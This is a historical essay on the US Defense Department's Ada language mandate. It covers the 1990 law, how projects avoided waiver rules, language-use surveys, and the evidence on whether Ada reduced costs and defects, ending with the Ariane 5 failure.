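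The Software Engineering Institute replied that it was too early for such evidence, because a major weapon's software took more than five years to develop and the benefits would come over as much as 20 years of use. The department made the same point and added that it had not tracked these costs for any other language. These replies explain why nobody could demonstrate savings by 1989, but not why the department had not started collecting the figures it would need later. A comparison over 20 years requires records from the first year, both for Ada projects and for similar projects in other languages.

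GAO recommended that the department collect performance data and appoint a committee of independent experts to assess Ada's savings and report to the Secretary of Defense. The department agreed that it needed data and said it had begun to gather some. It rejected the independent committee and said that new projects to measure savings would be "an inappropriate use of Defense funds". It wanted to leave the assessment to its own Ada officials, whose job was to promote the language.

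### Why Congress made it law

In the defense authorization act for 1983, Congress urged the department to introduce Ada faster and to limit the services' variations on it. In November 1990 it made Ada a legal requirement through section 8092 of Public Law 101-511, the *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 1991* (1990). After 1 June 1991, and "where cost effective", all of the department's software "shall be written in the programming language Ada", unless an official designated by the Secretary of Defense granted a special exemption.

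Feldman (1990), in *Legislative Mandate for Ada*, circulated the explanation that accompanied the bill. The legislators credited the 1987 order with stimulating a commercial supply of compilers and tools that met almost all of the department's needs. But they thought the department still used too many other languages, and that this was delaying the savings from Ada. They wanted to remove any doubt about a full transition to Ada, especially in systems other than weapons. They also told the department not to disrupt weapons already well into development, and exempted systems built around one signal processor.

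Less than two years earlier, GAO had told the House defense spending subcommittee that nobody had shown that Ada saved money. The legislators now assumed that it could, and blamed the lack of savings on the continued use of other languages. Their explanation was plausible, because a common language saves money only when many projects share it. But nobody could check it without the measurements GAO had asked for, and managers might have been avoiding Ada because it did not suit their projects.

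### What "where cost effective" meant

Congress did not define these three words, which determined how much software the law covered. Charles Sampson, replying to Feldman, pointed out that if Ada was not cost-effective for a project, the law seemed not to apply, so the project would need no exemption. He added that an official could still exempt a project for which Ada was cost-effective. Sampson thought Congress had meant that a project claiming Ada was too expensive would need an official exemption to confirm it, but the text did not say so. The section also included no penalty and did not require the department to report on compliance.

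The Air Force closed the first gap for its own projects in a policy letter of April 1991, reproduced in *Air Force's Interpretation of Ada "Cost Effective Policy"* (Kee, 1991). Offices had to treat Ada as the norm, and needed a full life-cycle cost analysis only when they proposed a solution that required a waiver. Commercial products that needed no waiver automatically counted as cost-effective. When an office compared Ada with another language, it had to spread the initial cost of Ada tools and training over all the Ada projects it expected in future, and charge no more than half to the current project.

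This accounting rule could change the result. Suppose a system would cost $10 million over its life in Ada and $11 million in another language, but the office must first spend $3 million on Ada tools and training. If the office charges the full $3 million to the first project, Ada costs $13 million and is the more expensive choice. If it expects six Ada projects and charges $500,000 to each, Ada costs $10.5 million and is cheaper. The method is fair if the later projects happen, but the result depends on a forecast by an office that may have reasons to prefer one outcome.

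The requirement outlasted the one-year spending act that introduced it. Congress repeated the provision in nearly identical words in the appropriations act for 1993. A legal memorandum posted by Garlington (1996) in *AFMC Position on Ada Law* shows that Air Force lawyers regarded this version as permanent, meaning that only a new act of Congress could remove it.

### How the services read the rule

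In the summer of 1991, GAO reviewed the department's response and found that the services had understood the 1987 directives differently. The Army and the Air Force required Ada in both weapons and information systems, such as those for payroll and supplies. The Navy required it only in weapons and allowed any approved language in information systems. On 24 June 1991, three weeks after the law took effect, the Navy extended its Ada requirement to information systems. The same day, the Secretary of Defense's office said in a memorandum that the law reinforced existing policy. The Army and the Air Force considered their rules sufficient and issued no new ones, apart from the Air Force's guidance on cost.

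The services still disagreed about when a project needed a waiver. The strictest policy required one for any new code in another language, while the loosest required one only if such code made up more than about 15 percent of the total. A program of 100,000 lines with 10,000 new lines in assembly language would therefore have needed a waiver under the strictest policy but not the loosest, so the number of waivers was a poor measure of how much software departed from Ada.

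By the time GAO reported in September, officials from the services and the Ada Joint Program Office had drafted a common waiver policy, and the department planned to settle the matter by the end of the year. GAO concluded that the written policies supported the intent of the law. It compared the policies and interviewed the officials responsible for them, but did not examine whether individual projects were using Ada.

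## 1984 to 1996: how projects avoided the requirement

Many project managers chose another language without requesting a waiver. The National Research Council, which heard from officials and contractors in 1996, concluded that many projects had ignored or manipulated the waiver rules. It also found that some managers were afraid to ask for a waiver and had used Ada where it was a poor choice.

### What a waiver request involved

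Each service had one senior office that could approve a waiver. In the Air Force, an August 1990 policy gave this power only to the assistant secretary for acquisition. Gray (1992) circulated the full text of the policy in *AF Ada waivers*. A request started with the unit that wanted the software and passed through its base, its major command and two headquarters offices before reaching the assistant secretary. The project needed an answer before it sent contractors its final request for proposals.

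The request had to show that the other language would be cheaper and better for the Air Force over the system's whole life. If that lifespan was unknown, the analysis had to cover ten years. It had to estimate the costs of development, maintenance, training and replacement, and discuss performance, risk and the chances of reusing the code. The organization that would maintain the software also had to state whether it could do so.

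The Army's procedure was similar. *Transition to Ada* (Ward 1994), a guide for the Army Corps of Engineers, reprinted the Army's rules of July 1990. Any office that reviewed a request could refuse it, but only the Army's director of information systems could approve it. Money already spent on a prototype in another language did not count as a reason for approval.

A manager who wanted a waiver generally had to make a separate case to a second group of senior officials, beyond the reviews that decided whether the project could go ahead. The two processes were linked in some cases. The Army wanted waivers settled before a project's first major milestone review, and the Air Force handled waivers for some large modifications together with the rest of the paperwork. The National Research Council wanted the waiver decision moved closer to the project.

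Managers also tended to treat a system as a single unit. The council gave the example of a project with new flight software, a simulator based on an existing one in C, and a ground test system that mixed new and old parts in several languages. Ada might suit the flight software but not the simulator. The council thought the policy pushed managers to either write the whole system in Ada or seek a waiver for all of it. The 1987 directive allowed a waiver for a single subsystem, but each waiver needed its own cost and risk analysis, so requesting separate waivers meant more paperwork.

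### Thresholds and exceptions

The loosest waiver threshold among the services, about 15 percent of the code, seems to come from the Army's rules. It applied only to assembly and similar machine-level code, for functions that had to run too fast or fit into too little memory for a high-order language. The Army also capped this code at 10,000 lines. The cap was the tighter limit once a program had more than about 67,000 lines of Ada, so a system with a million lines of Ada could include only about 1 percent machine-level code without a waiver.

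The Air Force required permission for any amount of code in a language other than Ada, but it had a lighter procedure, called an exception, that could cover a small project, a prototype, or a special function inside a system written mostly in Ada. An exception request was usually a few pages long and went to a lower office. Gray, a lieutenant who handled this paperwork, advised applying for an exception whenever the project qualified.

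The Navy's interim policy of June 1991, excerpted in *Navy's Ada Policy* (DePriest, 1991), also allowed exceptions for signal processors as long as the main computer ran Ada. The policy did not cover single-site projects that cost less than $50,000 to develop and less than $5,000 a year to maintain. Under such provisions, a project could lawfully use another language without appearing in any count of waivers.

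### Few requests, and most of them granted

GAO collected the figures for the 1980s, and the services gave the National Research Council those for the 1990s.

| Service | Period | Requested | Granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 1984–87 | 5 | 5 |
| Army | 1984–87 | 10 | 4 |
| Navy, commercial computers only | 1985–87 | 43 | 23 by July 1988 |
| Air Force | 1992–96 | Not reported | 14 |
| Army | 1992–96 | Not reported | 3 |
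| Navy | 1992–96 | Not reported | 14 |

Only the Army approved fewer than half of its requests. By mid-July 1988 the Navy had refused just two, but 17 were still pending, all for more than six months. For a manager with a contract to award, a delay that long could do as much harm as a refusal.

The Navy's waiver requests then seem to have almost stopped. Vice Admiral Tuttle, who decided them, told the Navy magazine *Chips* in July 1990 that he had not granted a waiver because nobody had asked for one in his first nine months. By then he had two to consider and thought one of them "ridiculous". Schweiger (1990) quoted the interview in *Ada Usage on Navy Programs*, in reply to a reader who had heard that two large Navy projects were starting full-scale development in C. Despite the lack of requests, Tuttle rated compliance in all three services as only slightly better than unsatisfactory.

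Gray wrote in September 1992 that the Air Force had not approved a single waiver as of that May. He presumably meant under the 1990 policy, since the service had approved all five requests of the mid-1980s. If so, most of the 14 Air Force waivers that the council later counted must have come after May 1992. Across all three services, the 31 waivers from 1992 to 1996 average about seven a year.

### The code inventory of 1994

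In June 1994 the Pentagon's head of information systems, Emmett Paige, commissioned a survey of the programming languages in use. Hook, Brykczynski and colleagues carried it out at the Institute for Defense Analyses and reported the results in *A Survey of Computer Programming Languages Currently Used* (1995). They picked weapon programs from the president's budget, found 281 that involved software, and added 38 major information systems. More than 60 percent of the programs they contacted replied.

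The table shows their estimates for general-purpose third-generation languages, which are ordinary high-order languages such as Ada, C and COBOL. Percentages are shares of all code written in those languages.

| Language | On the approved list | Weapon systems, million lines | Information systems, million lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Yes | 49.7 (33%) | 8.5 (22%) |
| C | No | 32.5 (22%) | 1.6 (4%) |
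| FORTRAN | Yes | 19.6 (13%) | 1.3 (4%) |
| CMS-2 (a Navy language) | Yes | 18.6 (13%) | None |
| JOVIAL (an Air Force language) | Yes | 13.8 (9%) | None |
| C++ | No | 5.2 (3%) | 2.1 (5%) |
| COBOL | Yes | 0.1 (under 1%) | 22.7 (59%) |
| Others | Some | 9.0 (6%) | 2.2 (6%) |

Weapon systems also contained about 30 million lines of assembly and machine code. When that code is counted, Ada made up about 26 percent of the weapon software in the survey.

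These figures are rough. To keep the form short, Hook and colleagues let respondents tick a range, so a program of 120,000 lines and one of 480,000 both counted as 300,000. Respondents also used their own methods of counting lines. The survey left out some or all of the software in research laboratories, highly classified systems and smaller programs, as well as software the department maintained from its operating budget. Hook and colleagues suspected that this last group contained more assembly language and more old versions of other languages.

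The survey recorded how much code existed in each language but not when it was written, so it does not show that two-thirds of weapon software broke the rule. Much of the CMS-2 and JOVIAL code belonged to systems that predated the Ada requirement and could keep their language until a major upgrade. Until 1991, department policy also allowed COBOL for a payroll system if it was cheaper over the system's life. Some of the newer code had a waiver or an exception.

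The National Research Council didn't allow for all of this when it compared Ada's one-third share with the small number of waivers and inferred that most projects using other languages had never applied for one. Its conclusion is still probably right. The best evidence is the code written in C and C++, neither of which was ever on the approved list. C++ went on commercial sale only in 1985, so practically all of the 5.2 million lines of C++ in weapon systems must be newer than the 1983 rule, though some of the C could be older.

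In the survey, 122 responses about weapon systems reported some use of C. The services are known to have granted 32 waivers in the 1980s and 31 from 1992 to 1996, but no figures have turned up for the years between. These waivers covered all kinds of software and all languages, and some of the later ones came after the survey. Old code and exceptions explain part of the difference between the reported use of C and the number of waivers, but probably not all of it. It is impossible to say how much of the C was unauthorized.

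Some have also cited the survey as evidence that the department reduced the number of languages it used. Hook and colleagues counted 37 third-generation languages, compared with 450 or more in the 1970s. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because the older one was an estimate that included dialects and the survey excluded them, although at least ten dialects of early JOVIAL were still in use. The variety very likely did shrink, but the National Research Council doubted that the Ada requirement was the only cause, since the department had never approved the second most common language. The computer industry was also introducing fewer new types of machine, and so fewer assembly languages.

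### No penalty for ignoring the rule

In *Ada and the Mandate*, Hagerty (1992) reported discussing the law's lack of penalties with Dave Kilian, an aide to the House defense spending subcommittee who said he had drafted the law. Kilian said the department was reporting very few waiver requests to Congress, which suggested nearly everyone was complying. Hagerty objected that commands might simply not be requesting waivers, and Kilian agreed this was possible. But he said Congress could not add penalties without evidence of widespread violations, or challenge a command without specific information about that command.

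Nobody was collecting that evidence. The most convenient figure was the number of waiver requests, which fell, and so looked better, when more projects broke the rule without asking for a waiver.

Paige supported the Ada requirement throughout his time in office, but *Unlock Ada's grip on DOD, report urges*, a Route Fifty trade press article on the council's findings, reported that neither he nor any other Pentagon official had cracked down on developers who used other languages without a waiver.

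Managers therefore saw more risk in requesting a waiver than in not requesting one. Many Pentagon staff told the National Research Council that waivers were hard to defend, and many project managers thought that a request would reflect badly on them. Judging by the approval figures, managers outside the Army probably overestimated the risk of refusal. They may still have been right that a request would hurt their reputations, which approval rates don't measure. Tuttle's interviewer had heard that he was not granting any waivers, and Tuttle said that he was finding projects that were being prepared in Ada without ever having come to him. His reputation for refusing waivers may have persuaded some managers to use Ada and others to avoid his office.

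The council judged that the waiver offices had the skill to handle the few requests they received, but not to assess the technical merits and long-term effects of all the requests the rule called for. The Defense Science Board, an advisory panel, had found in 1987 that the department lacked proper careers for software specialists, and advised it to plan for a continuing shortage. Cutbacks in the early 1990s seem to have driven many of the remaining experts into industry. Officials who knew little about software tended to rely on a narrow reading of the rules. The council thought waivers could work well in organizations where both sides understood software well enough to settle their differences.

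### Calling it commercial

Unmodified commercial products needed no waiver, so a project could avoid asking for one by describing its software as commercial. In August 1994 Paige and another senior official, Longuemare, told the services to buy commercial off-the-shelf software whenever it met their needs and to write the rest in Ada. Aharonian (1994), in *Paige's How To Get An Automatic Ada Waiver memo*, complained that they had not defined "commercial off-the-shelf". He argued that a contractor could buy C libraries for graphics, databases and communications and claim that only the small amount of code joining them was new.

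The Air Force and Navy policies defined an off-the-shelf product as an existing product that its maker supported and the government did not modify, but in practice offices stretched the term. Richard Riehle, an Ada consultant who replied to Aharonian, said that several Navy sites were building large applications with database tools such as dBASE and FoxPro. The sites called these applications commercial products because the tools were commercial, even though the department would have to pay to maintain the applications. Robert Dewar answered that buying a compiler off the shelf does not make the programs written with it off-the-shelf products. His reading fits the written definition, but apparently nobody was enforcing that definition at those sites.

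Another participant, Fred McCall, rejected Aharonian's account altogether. In his experience, avoiding Ada in defense work was very hard, even when another language made more sense. Both men could be describing what they had seen, because enforcement depended heavily on the office and the contract.

### Contractors and programmers

Contractors had little reason to care about the savings expected from Ada, because the department usually did not make them pay for maintenance. In April 1997 Garlington, an engineer at Lockheed Martin, asked other Ada users what they thought of a waiver request for signal-processing software in C++. According to the request, engineers preferred C++ because it made them more valuable to commercial employers, more of them would quit if they had to use Ada, and most of the tools and existing code were in C or C++. Dean Runzel, a software engineer, pointed out that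 the request left out maintenance. Garlington replied that the maintenance part was required and still had to be written, but that 20-year cost forecasts tended to be "somewhat subjective".

The case for a waiver could also depend on who would maintain the software. According to a contributor to the forum thread *Ada Waiver*, one component of the F-22 fighter got a waiver partly on the argument that C++ could be as cheap as Ada over the system's life if the original developer also maintained it. A company maintaining its own code gains less from Ada's declarations, but the arrangement kept the Defense Department dependent on one supplier, which Ada was meant to end.

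Programmers also had career reasons to avoid Ada. In spring 1996, the National Research Council counted more than 1,000 mentions of programming languages and tools in job advertisements in the *Los Angeles Times* and the *Washington Post*. Fewer than 3 percent were for Ada, while C and C++ each accounted for more than 23 percent. Defense budgets were falling and companies were laying people off, so even an engineer who thought Ada was the best choice for a missile might prefer to spend the next three years learning C++.

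This mattered less for the most specialized weapon software. Witnesses told the council that knowledge of radar or flight control was harder to find and more valuable than knowledge of any programming language. Engineers with that knowledge were in greater demand in defense than elsewhere, and their employers tried hard to keep them because replacements needed training and security clearances.

### Expensive tools and late connections

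By the 1990s Ada compilers were good, but moving to Ada still cost money at the start of a project. Ward listed license fees of $15,000 and $20,000 for the compilers on two of the Corps of Engineers' larger computers, plus a monthly maintenance charge. A compiler for personal computers cost about $970 a copy when bought in volume. Of more than 270 validated compilers, only three ran under MS-DOS, the standard system on office computers. Ward also recommended more than four weeks of courses for each programmer, because he expected little benefit from Ada unless programmers changed how they designed software.

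New hardware made the problem worse. When a new microprocessor appeared, a C compiler usually came first, then a C++ compiler, and often an Ada compiler last. A project that wanted the newest chip might have to wait for an Ada compiler or use a language that already had one.

Ada programs also had trouble working with commercial products. A program uses a database or a windowing system through an application programming interface, a set of calls that the product's maker publishes. Most makers wrote these interfaces for C. An Ada version often arrived months or years later and cost more. An Ada team could write its own, but this could take detailed knowledge of both the product and the Ada compiler, and the team might have to repeat the work when the product changed. In early Ada systems, the built-in multitasking and timekeeping that suited a missile also interfered with an office computer's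 operating system and with libraries in other languages.

As commercial software improved, these connections became more important. In 1983 a weapon project wrote nearly all its own software, but ten years later a logistics system might consist mostly of purchased parts. A delay in connecting those parts could outweigh any saving from safer code.

### Ada in the wrong place

Some offices followed the rule too strictly. The National Research Council heard of projects that had turned down better solutions in order to use Ada. For example, some tools for building screens and menus could save a lot of work, but projects often rejected them because they were not written in Ada or did not produce Ada code. A commercial product needed only a suitable interface for an Ada program to use it, but several people who spoke to the council believed the product had to be written in Ada.

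The requirement did particular harm by discouraging the use of specialized tools such as Visual Basic and PowerBuilder, which let programmers build small and medium-sized information systems much faster than any third-generation language did. Many of those systems did not need the reliability of a flight computer, so a manager who chose Ada for one to avoid asking for a waiver may have wasted public money while complying with the rule.

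The council did not count these cases, so nobody can say whether they cost more than the unauthorized use of C. It noticed that managers of successful Ada projects had usually chosen the language for technical and economic reasons. This is weak evidence about Ada itself, because managers who choose their tools carefully probably run better projects in any language.

### A smaller part of a larger market

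The department's need for software did not fall during these years, but its share of the market shrank because commercial demand grew so fast. The 1972 Air Force study had warned of this. By the mid-1990s, companies selling databases, networks and office software were investing heavily in tools for C, C++ and later Java, and the department could not match that investment.

The software analyst Capers Jones, whose estimates the National Research Council used, estimated that Ada accounted for about 2 percent of computer applications in the United States in 1996, and slightly more than 3 percent when measured by how much the programs did. He put the number of Ada programmers at about 90,000 of the country's 1.92 million professional programmers, just under 5 percent. In a 1994 market survey of four industries outside defense, nearly everyone who chose programming languages had heard of C and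 COBOL. Two-thirds had heard of Ada, but only one-fifth knew much about it.

Universities taught the languages employers wanted, and few taught Ada. A 1996 survey of more than 2,300 institutions worldwide found 285 that offered an Ada course, including only 6 of the 53 leading American computer science programs. The number of institutions using Ada in an introductory course had risen from 57 in 1993 to 147 in 1996, and a free compiler called GNAT had made the language much cheaper to try. But the council doubted that this growth would last without the department's support.

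With so few commercial customers, Ada tools remained a small business. The head of the Ada Resource Association put sales of compilers and tools at about $200 million a year. Makers had to recover their costs from relatively few buyers, which helped keep prices high. High prices gave projects another reason to choose C, which left Ada suppliers with even fewer customers. In 1994 Ward named Alsys, Telesoft and Verdix as the three major independent compiler makers. By 1996 mergers had made all three part of either Aonix or Rational, which also sold products for other languages.

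## 1985 to 1996: did Ada software fail less and cost less?

In 1989 the Defense Department still had no project to measure whether Ada saved money. Most of the later evidence comes from other organizations, including a compiler company, a NASA laboratory, private consultants and Boeing. Their results are fair evidence that Ada programs had fewer defects, but only weak evidence that they cost less.

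### One company, two languages

The most detailed comparison comes from the compiler maker Verdix, which wrote its products in both C and Ada. *Comparing Development Costs of C and Ada* (Zeigler, 1995) analysed the company's records after it merged with Rational in 1994. Verdix started in C in 1983, when no good Ada compiler existed, and began using Ada in 1986. It logged every change to its code for ordinary business reasons, so nobody had picked the projects to make a point about languages.

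By October 1994 the products contained about 1.3 million lines of Ada and 1.5 million lines of C, not counting comments and blank lines. A line of Ada had cost about $6.62 to develop and a line of C about $10.52. These costs are approximate because Zeigler doubled the programmers' base salaries to cover overheads. Customers had found 122 bugs in the Ada code (0.10 per 1,000 lines) and 1,020 in the C code (0.68 per 1,000 lines).

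Differences in skill probably don't explain this gap. Sixty of the 62 programmers worked in both languages, with the same debugger and test methods. Three-quarters had substantial experience in C before they joined, and fewer than a quarter had as much in Ada. The most experienced people tended to maintain the C code, which also had stricter coding rules and more built-in self-checks.

Figures per line can mislead if one language needs more lines for the same job. The National Research Council calculated from Zeigler's data that a new feature took 109 lines of Ada and 94 lines of C, so the Ada code was 16 percent longer. C cost 1.59 times as much as Ada per line ($10.52 divided by $6.62), but 1.37 times as much per feature (1.59 divided by 1.16). With the same adjustment, C's defect rate falls from 6.8 times Ada's per line (0.68 divided by 0.10) to about 5.9 times per feature.

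The 16 percent figure is uncertain because it depends on adding averages for two kinds of file. Zeigler found an average of 40 lines for each feature added to an Ada specification file and 69 for each one added to a body file, which add up to the 109 lines. The 94 lines for C are a similar sum. The correction therefore assumes that every feature changed one file of each kind.

Zeigler also counted all the updates that programmers had labelled as new features. But his tables assign each update to one kind of file, so a feature that changed both a specification and a body probably counted twice. This would have happened more often in Ada, where almost half of the feature updates were to specifications, compared with less than a fifth in C. Counting only body files avoids this double counting but leaves out some work, because many Ada specification files also contained working code.

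| Way of measuring output | Cost of C relative to Ada | Defects in C relative to Ada |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 1.6 | 7.0 |
| Lines, corrected for Ada's extra length | 1.37 | 5.9 |
| All feature updates | 1.6 | 7.3 |
| Feature updates to body files only | 1.0 | 4.5 |

Ada's cost advantage over C could therefore be anywhere from zero to about 60 percent, but C code had more than four times as many defects as Ada code by every count.

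A more serious problem is that Verdix used the two languages for different jobs. Its oldest and largest components were in C, and customers had more years to find bugs in them. To account for difficulty, Zeigler compared the ten most expensive groups of files in each language. The C files needed 0.62 corrections per new feature and the Ada files 0.39, a ratio of 1.6. For the whole code base the ratio was about 2, so Ada seems to have helped less with harder work.

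Verdix also replaced one component, an optimizer written in C, with a version in Ada. Over four years of service, customers reported 31 bugs in the C version and 10 in the Ada version, whose code was three times as long. However, different people wrote the Ada version, using a new design, and the company already knew what had gone wrong with the C version.

Zeigler's employer sold Ada tools, so it stood to gain from the result, although it also sold C and C++ tools. Zeigler thought that design, testing and the skill of programmers and managers had more influence than the programming language on whether a project succeeded.

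### NASA's simulators

NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory had recorded the costs and errors of satellite software at the Goddard Space Flight Center since 1976. In the mid-1980s it ran a rare direct test by having one team build a spacecraft simulator in Fortran and another build the same simulator in Ada. According to the Software Engineering Institute (1994), using Ada for the first time raised costs by 30 percent, and the early Ada work had error rates similar to Fortran's.

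The Ada team found that NASA's usual requirements document assumed a Fortran design, so the laboratory rewrote it for object-oriented design, which organizes a program around the things it represents, such as a sensor or a spacecraft. After that, the test could not separate the effects of Ada from those of the design method.

Later results looked much better for Ada. Between 1988 and 1994, Ada projects averaged 2.1 errors per 1,000 lines, compared with 4.8 for Fortran. These figures cover only errors the teams found during development, because the laboratory did not collect comparable data on failures in use.

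Much of that gap may come from the way the laboratory counted. *Impact of Ada in the Flight Dynamics Division* (Bailey, Waligora and Stark, in NASA's *Proceedings of the Eighteenth Annual Software Engineering Workshop*, 1993) counted statements instead of lines and included only new or modified code. Between the earlier and later projects, errors per 1,000 statements fell from 10.5 to 4.0 in Ada and from 9.8 to 4.8 in Fortran. The later Ada projects therefore had an error rate only 17 percent lower than the later Fortran projects.

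Ada's advantage over Fortran looks larger when errors are counted per line instead of per statement, because Ada statements were spread over more lines. In the latest projects, an Ada statement took up about four lines, including comments and blank lines, and a Fortran statement about three. At those rates, 4.0 errors per 1,000 Ada statements is 1.0 per 1,000 lines, and 4.8 per 1,000 Fortran statements is 1.6. The same errors therefore give Ada an advantage of 17 percent per statement and almost 40 percent per line.

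Reuse also affects error rates, because old code has already had many of its errors removed. The Software Engineering Institute listed five recent Ada simulators. Four were more than 90 percent reused code and had between 0.23 and 0.69 errors per 1,000 lines. The fifth was 69 percent reused code and had 2.39 errors per 1,000 lines.

The projects also differed in purpose, size and hardware. All the Ada programs that Bailey and his co-authors studied were simulators of about 60,000 lines that ran on VAX minicomputers, while the Fortran programs were ground support systems of about 200,000 lines that ran on IBM mainframes. The paper attributed the falling error rates to better design and to programmers reading each other's code, which the laboratory had introduced for both languages.

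Ada's effect on cost is just as hard to separate from the effect of reuse. Writing a new Ada statement cost somewhat more than writing one in Fortran. But the Ada teams built a library of general components that they could adapt to each satellite, and one project reused nearly 90 percent of its code unchanged. This reuse roughly halved the effort needed to deliver a statement. Fortran teams then adopted the same design ideas and built two large libraries, and their costs also fell, though by less.

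The laboratory's final assessment was *Impact of Ada and object-oriented design in the flight dynamics division* (Waligora, Bailey and Stark, 1995). According to the council, it found that Ada cost 40 percent less than Fortran for the same functions, because Ada's components achieved reuse with far fewer statements. A National Radio Astronomy Observatory (NRAO) summary under the same title credits the 40 percent to Ada and object-oriented design together. It adds that object-oriented Fortran increased reuse but did not cut costs, which conflicts with the 1993 paper. Ada may have made reuse cheaper, but the size of its contribution is unclear.

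NASA's advice on Ada changed as the agency gained experience with it. In March 1989, a working group recommended Ada as the agency's standard language while admitting that the agency had "very little experience" with it (NASA 1989). Four years later, Bailey and colleagues advised Goddard's flight dynamics division not to make Ada compulsory. The division still wrote 80 percent of its software in Fortran, partly because it had never found a satisfactory Ada compiler for its mainframes. Bailey and colleagues expected Ada to help more with programs that were larger and stayed in service longer than the division's simulators.

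### Private databases

Consultants had data on many more projects, but outsiders could not check the data. In 1996, Donald Reifer, a former director of the Ada Joint Program Office, compared 190 recent projects. The National Research Council reprinted his averages, and the table shows those for military software written in C, C++ and the 1983 version of Ada.

| Military software | Cost per line: Ada | C | C++ | Defects per 1,000 lines: Ada | C | C++ |
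|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airborne and space weapons | $150 | $175 | No figure | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Ground-based weapons | $80 | $65 | $50 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Command and control | $75 | $75 | $70 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Telecommunications | $60 | $50 | $50 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Information systems | $30 | $25 | $25 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 |

Ada had the fewest defects in every category, but it cost less per line than C in only one, airborne and space weapons. The council's main summary used only that category's figures to represent embedded weapon systems, which made Ada look cheaper for weapons in general than Reifer's full figures show. Reifer did not publish how many of the 190 projects used each language.

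These averages have the same problem with length as Zeigler's. One remedy is to count function points, a measure of how much a program does for its users. Capers Jones estimated in 1995 that a function point took an average of 71 lines in Ada, 128 in C and 53 in C++. By his averages, military information systems cost about $2,130 per function point in Ada, $3,200 in C and $1,325 in C++. On this measure Ada is now cheaper than C, but C++ is cheapest. Defects come to about 21 per 100 function points in both Ada and C++, and 77 in C.

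Jones's estimates range widely, from 60 to 170 lines for C and from 30 to 125 for C++. They also contradict the council's correction to Zeigler's data, in which Ada needed more lines than C. These conversions are too uncertain for cost per line to show which language was cheaper.

In 1994 Jones had also published figures for a telephone switching program of 1,500 function points. Each function point cost $1,760 in Ada, $2,966 in C and $1,180 in C++, and had 0.17, 0.29 and 0.14 defects respectively. The council noticed that these differences closely followed his averages for program length. C needed 1.80 times as many lines as Ada, cost 1.69 times as much and had 1.71 times as many defects. Jones therefore found little difference between the languages per line, even in defects, though Zeigler and Reifer had found a large difference in defects per line. He may have estimated some of the figures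 from program length instead of measuring them, but his source data were private.

One result did favour Ada on the cost of large programs. A 1992 MITRE study, which the council cited, found that effort on large Ada military projects rose roughly in proportion to size. In most software, effort grows faster than size because more people have to coordinate their work. A standard cost model raises size to the power of 1.2 for embedded or very large systems, so a program ten times as long takes about 16 times the effort, compared with about ten times in the Ada projects. Projects in other languages did worse than the model predicted. If the finding is right, Ada's extra cost on a small program could turn into a saving on a large one, but the study did not establish that the projects were otherwise alike.

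### The Air Force compares Ada with C++

By 1991 the main rival for new projects was C++, which adds object-oriented features to C. The U.S. Air Force's *Ada and C++* (1991) examined when a project might deserve a waiver to use C++. Its foreword and summary made clear that the department's commitment to Ada was not in question. All the contributing studies found "no compelling reasons" to grant such waivers.

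One contractor, CTA, compared 153 Ada projects with 23 in C++. Ada programs averaged 24 errors per 1,000 lines in integration testing, compared with 31 for C++, and 1 in final qualification testing, compared with 3 for C++. Ada cost $65 a line and C++ $55. Most of the C++ projects were commercial and did not need the documents and reviews that military contracts required, which made them cheaper. On the other hand, none of the seven companies using C++ had yet fully switched to it, while 26 of the 38 companies using Ada had.

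CTA's figures and Reifer's 1996 figures both show fewer defects in Ada, but they are not fully independent because CTA took much of its data from Reifer's company.

Another contractor, TRW, estimated that using Ada instead of C++ would save about 35 percent of development costs and 70 percent of maintenance costs on a command centre project. TRW asked experts to score the two languages on qualities such as readability and fed the scores into a cost model, so the estimate is a forecast based on opinion. It expected the savings to shrink to about 10 percent in development and 30 percent in maintenance after 1994 as tools for C++ improved. The Software Engineering Institute (1991) judged both languages adequate for information systems.

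### Boeing asks its suppliers for Ada

Boeing had much the same problem as the Defense Department. It bought the software for its airliners from suppliers, who had used many different languages on the 757 and 767. In 1985 its commercial aircraft division consulted several key suppliers and chose Ada as its preferred language. Over the following years Boeing and the suppliers evaluated compilers together and shared their experience through meetings and a newsletter. Boeing also wrote guidelines that limited safety-critical software to a subset of Ada.

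On the Boeing 777, suppliers used Ada for 60 percent of the systems and 70 percent of the code they developed. Most of the other new software was in C. Boeing greatly reduced the number of languages, and skilled teams with mature tools became somewhat more productive. Other teams struggled with Ada's complexity and compiler faults, and Boeing found it had underestimated the need for retraining.

Boeing found no correlation between the language a system was written in and the number of problems it had. This is weak evidence against Ada having greatly reduced defects, because it comes from a short account that Leonard Tripp, a Boeing employee, gave the National Research Council in 1996. The account included no problem counts or information about how difficult each system was. If suppliers used Ada for the harder systems, an equal number of problems could mean that Ada had helped.

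Boeing showed that a private buyer could get its suppliers to use Ada widely without requiring it everywhere. It had far fewer suppliers to persuade than the Defense Department did, and it worked with them on the compilers and training they would need.

### Ariane 5: an error the program detected

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight. An error in its Ada software caused the breakup, although the program had detected the error. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the failure to the two units that measured the rocket's position and motion. Both ran the same software, which engineers had taken almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

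Part of that software aligned the units before launch. It served no purpose after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds because Ariane 4 had once needed this in case of a late hold in the countdown. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, so a value related to that speed grew too large for the program to convert to a 16-bit whole number, which can be no higher than 32,767.

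The failed conversion, which the code did not protect, raised an exception. The specification required the unit to record the error and shut down its processor after any exception. The backup unit stopped first, and the active unit stopped for the same reason less than a tenth of a second later. The main computer then read the active unit's error report as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket turned sharply, and the force of the air tore it apart.

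Engineers had looked for this kind of error, identified seven variables that might cause it, and protected four. They left the other three unprotected partly to keep processor use within 80 percent of capacity, and partly because they believed those values could never grow too large. That belief was wrong for the value that failed on Ariane 5. Eachus (1998) remarked in an online discussion, *Fortran or Ada?*, that using Ada had helped the engineers find the potential problem, but they reviewed it with Ariane 4 in mind.

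A language check can detect that a number does not fit, but engineers still have to work out how fast a new rocket will fly and decide what the program should do when the check fails. The designers had assumed that any failure would be a random hardware fault, for which switching to a backup is sensible, but a software error affects both units at once. The board thought the units should have carried on with their best estimates of the rocket's position and motion. It also found that nobody had tested them with simulated data for Ariane 5's flight path, and that such a test would have exposed the fault.

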